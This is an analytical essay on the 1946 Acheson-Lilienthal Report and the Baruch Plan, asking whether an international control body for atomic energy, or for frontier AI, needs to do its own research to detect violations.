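# Should an International Control Body Do Its Own Frontier Research? The 1946 Atomic Plan and Proposals for AI

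## The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority

In March 1946, five consultants to the United States State Department completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It proposed an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own and run every atomic activity that led towards a bomb and license the rest. The agency would also do leading research itself, because the consultants thought that inspectors who did nothing but inspect would soon fail to recognize what they were looking at. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations as American policy. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the authority never came into existence.

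### Why three governments sought international control

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No other country yet had such a weapon, though Britain and Canada had helped develop it. On 15 November, President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a joint declaration. They gave their reasons for seeking international control: the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", there could be no adequate military defence against it, and no single nation could keep it to itself (Truman Library, 1945).

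The most disputed claim was that the American monopoly would not last. Barnard and colleagues conceded that there were strong arguments against it, since a bomb took so much industry and experience that other countries might never repeat the American effort. But they sided with those who doubted the monopoly would last, because competent scientists everywhere knew the main findings and countries were already building the necessary industry to raise their standard of living.

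Making atomic power required much the same methods as making bomb material, so publishing how to do one would largely reveal how to do the other. The three leaders offered to exchange basic science at once but withheld the industrial details until "effective enforceable safeguards" existed. They asked for a United Nations commission to work out what those safeguards might be.

The Soviet Union agreed to the commission at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow that December, more readily than the Americans had expected. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a short official history, the Soviets' one condition was that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, which became the main point of dispute six months later. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January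 1946 without a dissenting vote, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives.

### Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board

The US government now needed a proposal. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had appointed a committee on 7 January under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, both senior managers of American wartime science; General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War.

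These men were busy and wanted others to study the facts full time, so on 23 January they named a board of consultants. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the only physicist, had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The other three came from industry: Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Allen Thomas, technical director of the chemical firm Monsanto; and Harry Winne, General Electric's vice-president in charge of engineering policy.

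The board worked on the problem for more than seven weeks. Its members visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and spent days with scientists, industrial experts and geologists. From 25 February they met almost continuously. By their own account, they were "far apart at the outset" and expected only to list the options with the strengths and limits of each, but they ended in unanimous agreement. Oppenheimer seems to have contributed most to that agreement. The Department of Energy says that the board followed his lead in making the authority the centrepiece of its plan, and Summerscales (2026) calls him the primary author in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article from Los Alamos.

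Acheson's committee discussed two drafts with the board before sending the final version to Byrnes on 17 March. Byrnes published it as a basis for public discussion and said it was not a statement of policy.

### How uranium becomes bomb material

The plan rests on some basic physics. When a neutron, one of the particles inside atoms, strikes the nucleus of certain very heavy atoms, the nucleus splits. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the process keeps itself going as a chain reaction. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so anyone who wants an atomic bomb has to start with uranium ore. Thorium, which is slightly more abundant, cannot sustain one alone. The plan covered thorium as well because a country that already had a fair amount of uranium could use it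 to make more explosive material.

Uranium ore needs a lot of processing before it can be used in a bomb. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with a small amount of a lighter form, uranium-235, which bomb-makers need. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but it is difficult because the two forms are chemically alike and differ only slightly in weight. In 1946 it required the huge plants at Oak Ridge, which used enormous amounts of power.

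The other way to make a bomb uses a reactor, then called a "pile", which keeps a chain reaction running at a controlled rate. Uranium-238 in the reactor absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also works as an explosive. Another plant then has to extract the plutonium chemically from the used uranium. The United States did all this at Hanford, in Washington State. Barnard and colleagues use "separation plant" for both kinds of plant that produce bomb material, those that enrich uranium and those that extract plutonium, which can confuse a modern reader.

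A reactor also produces heat, which can be used to generate electricity. The same reactor can therefore serve both a power company and a weapons programme, and an outsider cannot tell what the owner intends by looking at the building.

### What the authority would do, and what nations would keep

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three problems of making an atomic bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and making a weapon from the uranium or plutonium. Only the Atomic Development Authority could carry out dangerous activities under the plan.

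| Activity | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority only |
| Enriching uranium | The authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The authority only |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | The authority only |
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Anyone |
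| Running small research reactors | Nations, under licence |
| Running large power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Nations, under licence and with some supervision |

"Denatured" fuel was uranium-235 or plutonium to which the authority had added something that spoiled it for bombs but not for reactors. A government could remove the additive, but the consultants thought that this would need complex installations and considerable skill. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel of one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. The licensed half of the plan relied heavily on this idea, which was mistaken. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that people at the time believed in fuel that nobody could turn to dangerous uses, but that such fuel is not technically possible.

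The authority would be a United Nations agency with its own charter and an international staff. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and keep surveying for new deposits. It would take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none gained a military advantage by hosting them. Only the authority's own reactors could make fuel for the licensed ones, so the consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

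Licensing would rely on the authority's ownership of the fuel. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, obtain a licence and lease the fuel from the authority, and the lease would give the authority's staff a right to enter the facility. The consultants were more tentative about places where the staff had no such right. The authority might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to grant access.

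International ownership would also change what counted as a violation. Under the plan, any uranium mine that did not belong to the authority would be illegal whatever its owner intended, so its existence alone would be a warning. If a treaty instead let nations mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what the ore was for.

In the covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) and his committee told Byrnes that the plan would take effect in stages, covering raw materials first, then production plants and finally explosives. The United States would share its secrets with the authority in much the same order, with knowledge of how to build the bomb coming last. The letter did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs. The committee also estimated that the first disclosures might save as much as one year for a well-equipped country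 that could otherwise build a bomb in five.

### Baruch's changes

Truman asked Bernard Baruch in March 1946 to present the American case at the United Nations. Baruch was seventy-five, had grown rich in finance, and had advised presidents since the First World War, and Congress trusted him. Wu reports that Baruch resented the publication of the consultants' plan because it threatened to reduce him to a "messenger boy".

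Baruch still adopted most of the plan. The Department of Energy judges that his one major change concerned punishment. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, an omission Baruch thought dishonest. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) prints his speech of 14 June to the UN commission, in which he listed offences from possessing a bomb to obstructing the authority's work and asked for swift and certain penalties. Under the UN Charter, any one of five powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block a penalty. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought there would be little time to respond, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months,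 and sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The veto was probably not worth fighting over. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that if the system had broken down, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, which no veto could prevent. They also find that Baruch changed the plan by leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies and by seeking a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, so that Moscow would reveal secrets before Washington had given up much.

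Baruch kept the authority's research role in full. He told the commission that the authority "must itself be the world's leader" in atomic knowledge and that it alone should have the right to study atomic explosives.

### The Soviet proposal and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan for disarmament first and a system of control afterwards. Governments would sign a treaty against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so Gromyko was in effect asking it to disarm before anyone could check whether other countries were keeping to the treaty.

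Zaidi and Dafoe write that historians believe the Soviet government expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, similarly suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid close attention to the Soviet position but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had and was also negotiating for show.

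At the end of December the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Wu, the Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the subject back to the commission in March 1947, and the commission admitted deadlock in May 1948. The General Assembly agreed to suspend the work in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August.

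### The question the plan left open

The diplomats fought mostly over the veto and over who should give up what first, but they also disagreed about research. Wu lists the authority's right to study atomic weapons among the points that Soviet amendments put in dispute in 1947. Nobody ever ran such an agency, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957, has a more limited role. The collapse of the talks is therefore poor evidence on whether research would have made the authority better at its job.

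The consultants' claim still has to be judged on its merits. A control body is any international organization that must ensure states or companies keep to limits on a dangerous technology. Does it need a research mandate, a legal duty or right to do research in the field it controls? Or can an inspection-only body, which checks the work of others and develops nothing of its own, know enough to detect cheating?

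People now ask this about artificial intelligence, another fast-moving technology with great civil value and possible military uses. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, whom Summerscales quotes, asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan with AI in mind, list several limits to the comparison. They note that private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology, and that nuclear activity is easier to verify from outside than AI work.

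Under the 1946 plan, the American government would have handed over Oak Ridge and Hanford, so the authority would have started work with both. An AI body that wanted to do frontier research would have to get its compute and models some other way. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those not yet released. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run a model. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it.

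## Why the 1946 report said inspectors must also be researchers

The consultants started with inspection, as most people did in the winter of 1945–46. Nations would promise not to make atomic bombs, and an international agency would send inspectors to check. After studying this idea in some detail, all five consultants abandoned it and agreed that a ban which relied on inspection alone held out "no prospect of security".

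The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspection alone would fail mainly because of rivalry between nations. A country that is allowed to mine uranium and run reactors, and has only promised not to turn the product into bombs, already has much of a weapons programme. Its neighbours know this, doubt the promise and have a motive to start secret work of their own. The report held that no inspectorate, however clever, could cope with that pressure. Its remedy was international ownership of the mines and plants. An agency could own those without doing any original science, so research was not central to this argument.

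The 1946 report gives four arguments that inspectors must also be researchers, though they are scattered through the text and often combined. First, inspectors who did no research would fail to recognize new ways of cheating. Second, only a well-informed agency could tell when a harmless activity had become dangerous. Third, good people would not join an agency that only did policing. Fourth, an agency that built the plants could make them easy to inspect. Some of these arguments support running reactors, or having good access, more than they support frontier research.

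### Recognizing a new way to cheat

Much of the technical reasoning came out of the consultants' meetings with a committee of experts that the Manhattan Project had set up to study inspection. Manson Benedict chaired it, and its members included the physicists Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher and Philip Morrison. The consultants came away convinced that every stage from ore to weapon needed some control, that no single checkpoint would do by itself, and that the controllers had to know the operations as thoroughly as the operators did. They also concluded that the agency had to do research and development of its own, because atomic energy was "an essentially living art". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

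1. The technology is changing fast, so new ways of making bombs and bomb material will turn up.
2. Inspectors cannot look for a process if they have never heard of the principle it works on.
3. A government that means to cheat will hide any discovery that helps it to do so, and inspectors cannot count on reading about it.
4. The control body must therefore be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as any evader.
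5. A body that only polices will soon fall behind, and a body that develops the technology will not.

The consultants' best example, later in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, is the enrichment plant. The Oak Ridge plants were hard to hide because they were large and used a lot of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of enrichment plants, but added that it was "not a law of nature". If somebody learned to enrich uranium in an ordinary factory building, inspectors looking for another Oak Ridge would miss it. The worry was sensible, since the gas centrifuge later made much smaller plants possible.

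The argument that inspectors must also be researchers is strongest for lawful plants, where inspectors have to tell proper from improper use of equipment that the operators know better than they do. But the plan would have taken the most dangerous plants away from nations. Inspectors would then mostly have been looking for activity that was illegal whatever its purpose, which the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* itself says is much easier to detect. Finding an unlicensed uranium mine takes geologists, good maps and a right of entry, but not the ability to invent a new reactor. The consultants expected the authority to inspect only raw materials on a large scale, and they thought that a bomb programme big enough to be a threat would be impossible to hide.

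The consultants were also more confident in the science than the recognition argument suggests. In its chapter on the state of knowledge, the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that the field had "firm anchor points". One was that bombs needed uranium, and nothing suggested that this would soon change. The chapter was responding to claims that atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay, and that no treaty could keep up. Its confidence is in tension with the claim that a police agency would be out of date almost at once. If the anchor points hold, an agency that tracks uranium can miss much of the new science and still detect violations.

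The consultants partly answered this by separating new facts about nature, which they thought unlikely to upset the plan, from ingenious uses of known facts, which they expected to keep coming. A cheaper way to enrich uranium would be one such use. It would still need uranium, but it might take less room and less time. Time mattered because one of the tests for any scheme in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was that danger signals should come early enough for other countries to act. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the authority's plants would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, but they based this on the methods of 1946. An agency that didn't know about a faster method would still notice the seizure, but it would overestimate how long the world had to respond.

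A control body with a monopoly on the dangerous work therefore needs advanced knowledge of a fairly narrow kind, which most frontier research does not produce. It has to know about any route to a bomb that avoids uranium or uses much less of it, and about any process small enough to hide or fast enough to finish before the alarm is raised.

Oppenheimer tended toward the same view when he testified to a committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission in April 1947. In *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (Oppenheimer, 1947), he advised forbidding only work that needs significant quantities of nuclear fuel, because an agency that is "any good" will know where the fuel is. He disagreed here with the American working paper because he saw little point in forbidding people to think about bombs. He still wanted the agency to have large laboratories, but some of the research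 he had in mind was on detection, such as whether a hidden plant gives off telltale radioactivity and whether instruments can reliably pick up a bomb test in a remote area. Research on questions like these is a much smaller mandate, because a body can do it without leading the world in the technology it controls.

### Whether knowing requires doing

The recognition argument ends with the claim that a body has to do the work in order to keep up with it. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* offers some support for this. Its last part, which discusses what the United States would give up, describes American know-how as "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons". Other countries could learn the theory from documents and still lack the experience. Oppenheimer told the UN much the same thing when he warned those who hoped to spread knowledge by declaring it open that "it is very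 hard to give away a secret". He explained that people have to work at it week after week because these things are complex. If know-how is this hard to convey in writing, inspectors who only read reports will understand less than they think.

However, both remarks are about mastering the technology, and an inspector only has to recognize a bomb programme. The consultants' own experience shows how much people can learn through access. Lilienthal and Barnard were not scientists and did no research. They had what Barnard and colleagues call "unlimited access" to the facts, and they relied heavily on experts who had done research, such as Benedict's committee, to explain them. In under two months they learned enough to help write a plan for controlling the whole field. They told their readers that other laymen could do the same with suitable help.

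The plan's timetable also counts against the stronger claim. Explosives came last in it, and Acheson's committee described research on them as an "adjunct" to the authority's other duties. For some years, then, the authority would have been looking for secret bomb programmes without having studied bombs itself, and the consultants evidently thought it could still do that job.

Experience of hands-on research probably matters most for predicting what will come next. An engineer who has spent a year trying to shrink an enrichment plant has a sense of which failed ideas might yet work, which is hard to pick up on a visit. Benedict's committee could advise the consultants so well because the wartime project was so recent. The disagreement over whether a control body should do its own research or borrow people from elsewhere is largely about how quickly such experience becomes outdated. The consultants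 thought this would happen "within a very short period of time". They gave no evidence for that pace, and little existed in 1946, since fission had been discovered only seven years earlier.

### Saying when a safe activity has become dangerous

The plan let nations do any atomic work that could not lead to a bomb, so someone had to decide which work was dangerous. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to re-examine it deserved no confidence.

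The consultants reasoned that the line depends on technical knowledge, which changes. Suppose someone finds a way to make a bomb out of a material that nobody has thought to control. Until the authority hears of it, a government can stockpile the material lawfully, and even inspectors with perfect access will report no violations. The authority therefore has to learn of the discovery before a government exploits it, and the consultants thought that only "the best informed agency" could be relied on to do so. This was their main reason for wanting the authority to study atomic explosives.

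This argument holds even though an unlicensed mine would be illegal in itself. International ownership makes violations easy to detect, but only after someone has used knowledge from research to decide what the agency must own.

Denaturing, on which the licensing of large power reactors depended, was an early test of the argument. The consultants warned that future developments might make denatured material usable in weapons, but many readers treated the idea as settled, and a clarification added to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cited "public misunderstanding" about how much safety denaturing offered. In the text of his speech printed by Atomic Archive, Baruch said that the public seemed to have overestimated that safety. A year later Oppenheimer admitted that he did not know how useful denaturants would be and that, as far as he knew, none of his American colleagues did either. He suggested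 that one of the agency's laboratories might try to prove that a denatured material would explode.

Inspectors could not have settled the matter by watching reactors, however closely, because it was a question about bombs. An agency that had no knowledge of weapons and could not draw on anyone else's might have kept licensing power reactors for years on a false assumption.

Fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the sun, is a less clear case. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that people would not be able to sustain it on earth for the foreseeable future. Oppenheimer told the UN that the schemes he had seen would not work but that no law of nature ruled them all out, so the agency should be free to explore any that looked sound. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, which showed that the report's forecast was poor and suggests that Oppenheimer was right to keep the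 question open. But that bomb still needed a fission bomb to set it off, so an agency that controlled all the world's uranium would have controlled it too.

The argument is weakest where it says "only". An agency can learn about a new danger from other laboratories if they do the same work and publish it. Under the plan, nobody else could lawfully experiment with atomic explosives, so the authority's monopoly created the gap in knowledge that its research was meant to fill. Where governments or companies carry on with the dangerous work themselves, a control body can ask them what they have found, but they may not answer candidly because they have an interest in where the line is drawn.

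An agency could correctly identify a new danger and still be outvoted on moving the line. The consultants left open which changes would need the approval of individual governments, which would go to a UN organ such as the Security Council, and which the authority could make alone.

### Getting good people to inspect

Inspecting nationally owned plants would have required many capable people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers that the lighter form passes through slightly faster. These inspectors would have checked accounts and measuring instruments and questioned staff of every rank. The agency would also have had to keep track of where scientists and technicians worked, and probably students too. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else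 would. They also expected trouble over threats and bribes, and thought the ill feeling would wear down the inspectors' morale.

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not expect able people to put up with a job that was only policing. Inspectors would have "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The report's chapter on peaceful uses compared the job with that of the prohibition squads that had enforced the American ban on alcohol, and suggested that it would attract the same kind of man. Airlines, by contrast, had no trouble finding good young staff, because air transport was growing and people could see a future in it. Atomic energy could attract such people to a security agency, provided that the agency developed it as well as policing it.

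The plan therefore combined research and inspection. The authority would send its scientists to licensed laboratories "in the dual role of research workers and inspectors". Its engineers would often visit licensed power reactors, mainly to advise the operators, and would inspect the reactors on the same visits. The consultants expected this to work far better than direct inspection, since the visitors would know more than their hosts and have something to offer them. They also noted that an authority that produced and licensed power would learn a lot about who needed electricity, which could help it detect secret enrichment plants because they used so much.

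The evidence for all this is thin. It consists of the comparison with prohibition squads and airlines and the consultants' judgement of character, although Oppenheimer, who had staffed Los Alamos, was well placed to judge. In *Atomic Explosives*, Oppenheimer (1946) went further than the joint report. He imagined a world that had given up uranium mining altogether, so that inspectors had one simple thing to look for. He doubted that an inspection-only agency would have the skill or endurance even for that, which is a strong claim because an easier inspection job is hard to imagine.

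The figure of 300 inspectors is a reason for international ownership, because inspecting a nationally owned plant would be a large and unpopular undertaking. It does not support the conclusion that inspectors must also be researchers, since much of their work would have been careful auditing and questioning, and little of it would have called for original physics.

The comparison with airlines also suggests only that the agency needs interesting work with a future, and it might recruit well without studying bombs. Power reactors, medical isotopes and a world survey of uranium might all have provided such work. When the consultants gave examples of development work that would keep staff alert, they named reactors and prospecting.

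Putting different kinds of work in the same laboratory also causes trouble. Oppenheimer warned the UN about "the rivalry of two incompatible snobisms". He said that scientists get irritated by developers' practical concerns, that developers think scientists are lazy, and that a laboratory soon becomes all one or all the other. He recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi had arrived at Los Alamos and reported, somewhat horrified, that the people there were "actually interested in developing atomic weapons". Oppenheimer gave this rivalry as a reason to keep pure research apart from development. He did not apply it to inspection, but inspectors would probably have low status among researchers, and researchers who think checking is beneath them may do it badly.

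He also estimated that the authority, when it was flourishing, might employ ten per cent of the world's physicists and chemists and perhaps five per cent of its chemical and mining engineers, so it would have to recruit far more people than a few idealists.

### Designing plants that are easy to check

How hard a plant is to inspect depends on decisions made before construction starts: which process to use, how to lay out the building, how to keep the accounts and where to build. A national operator will choose mainly for output, and one that wants to keep the option of a bomb may prefer a plant that is hard to audit. The consultants argued that an agency responsible for both development and safety would weigh the two together. It might leave an ore deposit unmined because it could not keep reliable accounts of what came out, or choose an enrichment method because it was easier to control,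 even if it was not the cheapest.

The consultants attached great weight to the argument that research would help the authority influence plant design. It is their most practical argument and the one that needs the least research. The plan shows how an agency could influence a design without owning the plant. Nations would have built the licensed power reactors, and the authority would have reviewed the drawings to make sure there was nowhere to insert uranium or thorium, from which the reactor could make new bomb material. The design also had to prevent the operator from replacing any iron or lead in the structure with something else. An agency can insist on such things if it sees the plans in time and understands them. The consultants expected the authority to get that understanding partly from its own research and partly from its relations with other laboratories.

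An authority that owns and develops a technology can steer all of it towards forms that are easy to control, whereas a reviewer can only approve or reject what others propose. If the authority had been the only organization designing large plutonium reactors, there might never have been a hard-to-control design to reject. This advantage depends on the authority having no competitors or being well ahead of them.

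It also leaves the authority checking its own plants. The consultants saw this and proposed that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the authority as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversee American agencies. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* adds that nations must be "thoroughly informed at all times" about what the authority is doing. But the UN body would do no atomic research. If inspectors who do no research cannot recognize cheating by a government, it is hard to see how diplomats could recognize it in an agency that knew more than any government. The consultants could reply that the authority would draw its staff from many countries and would have less to hide. That may be so, but they were still trusting overseers who did no research to check the best-informed body of all.

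### As well informed as a cheat, or ahead of everyone

The consultants never settled on how much the authority had to know. When they argued against inspection, they said the authority should be at least as well informed as anyone who might try to evade control. They wanted it to be the best informed agency of all when they discussed the line between safe and dangerous work. Baruch made this higher standard the rule when he asked for "the world's leader".

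Leadership would be much harder to achieve than parity. For parity, the agency has to match only the likely cheats, so if they are some way behind the frontier, it can be too. To lead, it must outdo every laboratory year after year, including those with no intention of breaking the rules.

There is still a reasonable case for the agency to lead, because nobody can tell whether it has matched a secret programme. An agency that has kept up with all published research may still be behind the government running that programme, and a lead over every known laboratory gives it some margin against secret work. The lead doesn't guarantee detection, because a violator needs only one effective technique, and even the best laboratory in the world can miss it.

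Baruch gave a further reason, saying that besides its legal rights the authority would have "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". He did not explain how this power would work, but it could plausibly have helped an agency with no army in two ways. Governments would want what the authority knew, so they would lose something by shutting out its engineers or breaking with it. And a government that began a secret programme would start behind the authority, with less chance of surprising anyone. The consultants had a milder version of this idea, imagining that operators would welcome inspectors for their advice.

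Baruch's idea of using the authority's knowledge as a means of pressure conflicts with Oppenheimer's view of secrecy. Oppenheimer wanted "complete and absolute openness" between the authority's laboratories and all others, even about explosives, because he thought such knowledge was more dangerous when few people had it. An authority that published everything would have little to bargain with except practical skill that cannot be learned from publications. Oppenheimer thought this skill was worth a lot, but a determined country could acquire it with time and effort. Governments would have had to choose between using the authority's knowledge as pressure and sharing it, and neither man explained how they could do both.

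### What the case takes for granted

Much of this reasoning depends on conditions that the consultants wrote into their plan or found in the physics of the time, most importantly the authority's monopoly on dangerous work. Under the monopoly, any unlicensed plant would have been a warning in itself, and the authority could feasibly have led research because it would have had no lawful rivals in the most important fields. By 1947 Oppenheimer was content to limit the monopoly to atomic explosives, reactor development that used large amounts of fuel and, possibly, radioactive poisons. Without any monopoly, the authority would have been one good laboratory among several. Private companies already do most of the work on AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe add that newcomers can enter the field more easily than they could enter atomic energy, so an AI body would start without the monopoly that the consultants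 assumed in 1946.

The argument also depends on there being civil work that people want to do. Oppenheimer said in 1946 that the authority could not have a healthy life if there were "nothing of value to do with atomic energy". He told the UN that atomic power would take thirty to fifty years to add substantially to the world's energy supply, and that at that stage the peaceful uses were almost entirely research and development. The authority would therefore have offered some of the best jobs in a field that had hardly any industry. AI has many attractive civil uses, but as Zaidi and Dafoe note, it is already a major economic technology, so a control body would have to compete with companies for staff.

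Openness is a third requirement. The authority could not make every discovery itself, however good its laboratories, so the consultants counted on constant contact with outside scientists to keep it informed of the rest. They wanted competition in the safe parts of the field partly to prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding", and they thought it unwise to shut outside experts out of the dangerous parts. If governments or companies keep their best work secret, the agency can learn of it only by repeating it, which costs far more than hearing about it from the scientists who did it. The Soviet Union, which objected even to stationing inspectors permanently in a country, was never likely to offer that kind of contact.

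Finally, the plan depended on a scarce material that every bomb-maker needed. The consultants said that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protecting the world from its misuse would be "vastly more difficult". They claimed only that controlling uranium and thorium had a reasonable prospect of working for the next decade or two. Even that may have been optimistic, since prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it.

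This last condition weakens the case for research. The more reliably an agency can control a material that every violator needs, the less it has to know about what violators might do with it. Without such a material, the agency has to rely more on knowledge. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. If compute proves harder to track, or if new methods need much less of it, an AI body would need more frontier knowledge than the Atomic Development Authority did, and without a monopoly it would have more trouble getting it.

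## The authority's planned research on atomic explosives

The monopoly would have been strictest for atomic explosives. In his June 1946 speech, which Atomic Archive reprints, Baruch said that nations should be free to do other atomic research under reasonable licences, but that the authority should have the "sole and exclusive right" to study explosives. Much like the consultants, he argued that a less well-informed agency might miss illicit bomb-making and misjudge which work was dangerous.

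These are reasons for the authority to study bombs, but not for making everyone else stop. Oppenheimer justified that restriction separately ten months later, in testimony that also explained what weapons research the authority would do.

### What a peaceful agency would want to know about bombs

Oppenheimer spoke on 29 April 1947 to the control committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had working papers from several delegations. He assumed nations would develop atomic energy together, though he admitted this principle was controversial.

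He thought it hardly reasonable for anyone to study how to deliver atomic bombs, how to fuse them or how to make them with slightly less material, "except with war-like intent". But he thought some questions might need study "even in a peaceful world": which materials can explode, what principles of assembly work, and what really happens in an atomic explosion. He believed that nobody yet fully understood the possibilities or the limits. He also doubted that people could feel confidence in "a system of security which leaves unanswered questions" when experiments could answer them.

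The division roughly matches what inspectors could use. A better fuse makes a bomb more reliable but does not help an inspector find one. If a new material turns out to explode, the agency has another substance to control. The method of assembly matters because a bomb has to bring its uranium or plutonium together very quickly, and a better method can work with less material. If designers learned to make a bomb from half as much plutonium, the agency would have to worry about much smaller losses from its stores.

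By that reasoning, research on economical bomb designs belongs in both categories. Oppenheimer classed only "minor improvements" as warlike. A gain of five per cent, the figure he used later in the testimony, would hardly matter to an inspector, but a large one would matter a great deal, and researchers often can't tell beforehand which they will get.

Another reason he mentioned for studying explosives was their possible peaceful use in blasting or controlling the weather. He was not very hopeful about this but wanted to leave the possibility open.

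All this would have taken little effort. Oppenheimer told the committee that writers on the subject had given explosives far too much prominence, and that the work would probably involve only "one or two laboratories poking around" on fundamentals. He thought a decade might pass without anyone at the agency having an idea worth testing, but he still wanted the charter to allow the research so that the agency could act if someone did.

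### Three grades of responsibility

Explosives were a small part of a large research programme. Following suggestions in the French working paper, Oppenheimer distinguished three grades of responsibility that the agency might have for a field of research.

| Grade | Fields he gave as examples | What the agency would do |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Reactors, nuclear fuel, raw materials, safety and detection, an understanding of explosives | Make sure the work gets done, and do much of it in large laboratories of its own |
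| Facilitative | Work with small reactors, such as irradiating samples | Make sure that competent scientists everywhere have the equipment, and perhaps run it for them |
| Secondary | Basic physics, chemistry and biology | Wish the work well, and perhaps own a large particle accelerator |

A field was primary if the agency could not carry out its other duties without it. Explosives were primary because the agency had to understand them to provide security, even if only a few people worked on them. Basic physics was in the lowest grade, although many people assumed it was closely connected to atomic energy. Oppenheimer compared this connection to the one between quantum theory and organic chemistry. A chemist needs quantum theory to explain organic chemistry fully but can manufacture TNT without it.

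The primary work called for laboratories like wartime or large industrial ones, with planned programmes and big staffs. Oppenheimer suggested about half a dozen, enough to spread them around the world while keeping each large enough for coordinated work. Even if explosives took up one or two of them, most of the staff would have worked on reactors, fuel and raw materials. He expected the whole enterprise to employ a tenth of the world's physicists and chemists, so that figure doesn't show how many weapons research needed.

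Oppenheimer said that by primary responsibility he did not mean that the agency should forbid others to take part. In most of these fields, it would have had to earn its position by competing with universities, companies and national laboratories.

### What others could still do

Oppenheimer would have written into the charter a monopoly for the agency in only two fields, and possibly a third, for reasons that had little to do with keeping the agency ahead. The first field was atomic explosives, because a government could use its own research on them only for war. The second was reactor development that needed large amounts of fuel, because a government that diverted the fuel would be a military menace, "perhaps not a major menace but a disagreeable menace". The possible third was the use of radioactive waste as poison. Oppenheimer did not know whether this would be an effective weapon, but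 he did not want the agency to give governments a million curies of radioactive barium, an enormous quantity, to find out.

For Oppenheimer, the monopoly followed from the danger of the work, whereas Baruch had argued that the authority needed it in order to lead. The difference affects how broad the ban should be. A ban meant to keep dangerous material out of national hands can be limited to the material, but keeping the agency best informed is a reason to cover calculations and ideas as well.

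The American working paper would evidently have forbidden people even to think about atomic explosives. Oppenheimer wanted to ban only work with significant quantities of nuclear fuel, and he expected a ban on thinking to be hard to enforce. He did not believe anyone could stop general staffs from "brooding about targets to bombard", or about aircraft and fuses, and would only implore them not to.

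His version is much easier to enforce, because inspectors can count fuel but have no way to check what people are thinking. But it would have let a national team calculate bomb designs on paper and test the mechanical parts with ordinary explosives and harmless metals, as Los Alamos had done during the war. The team could not have confirmed that a design worked, but it would have been ready to build quickly if its government ever seized some plutonium. The American wording would have made such a team illegal, but probably no easier to find.

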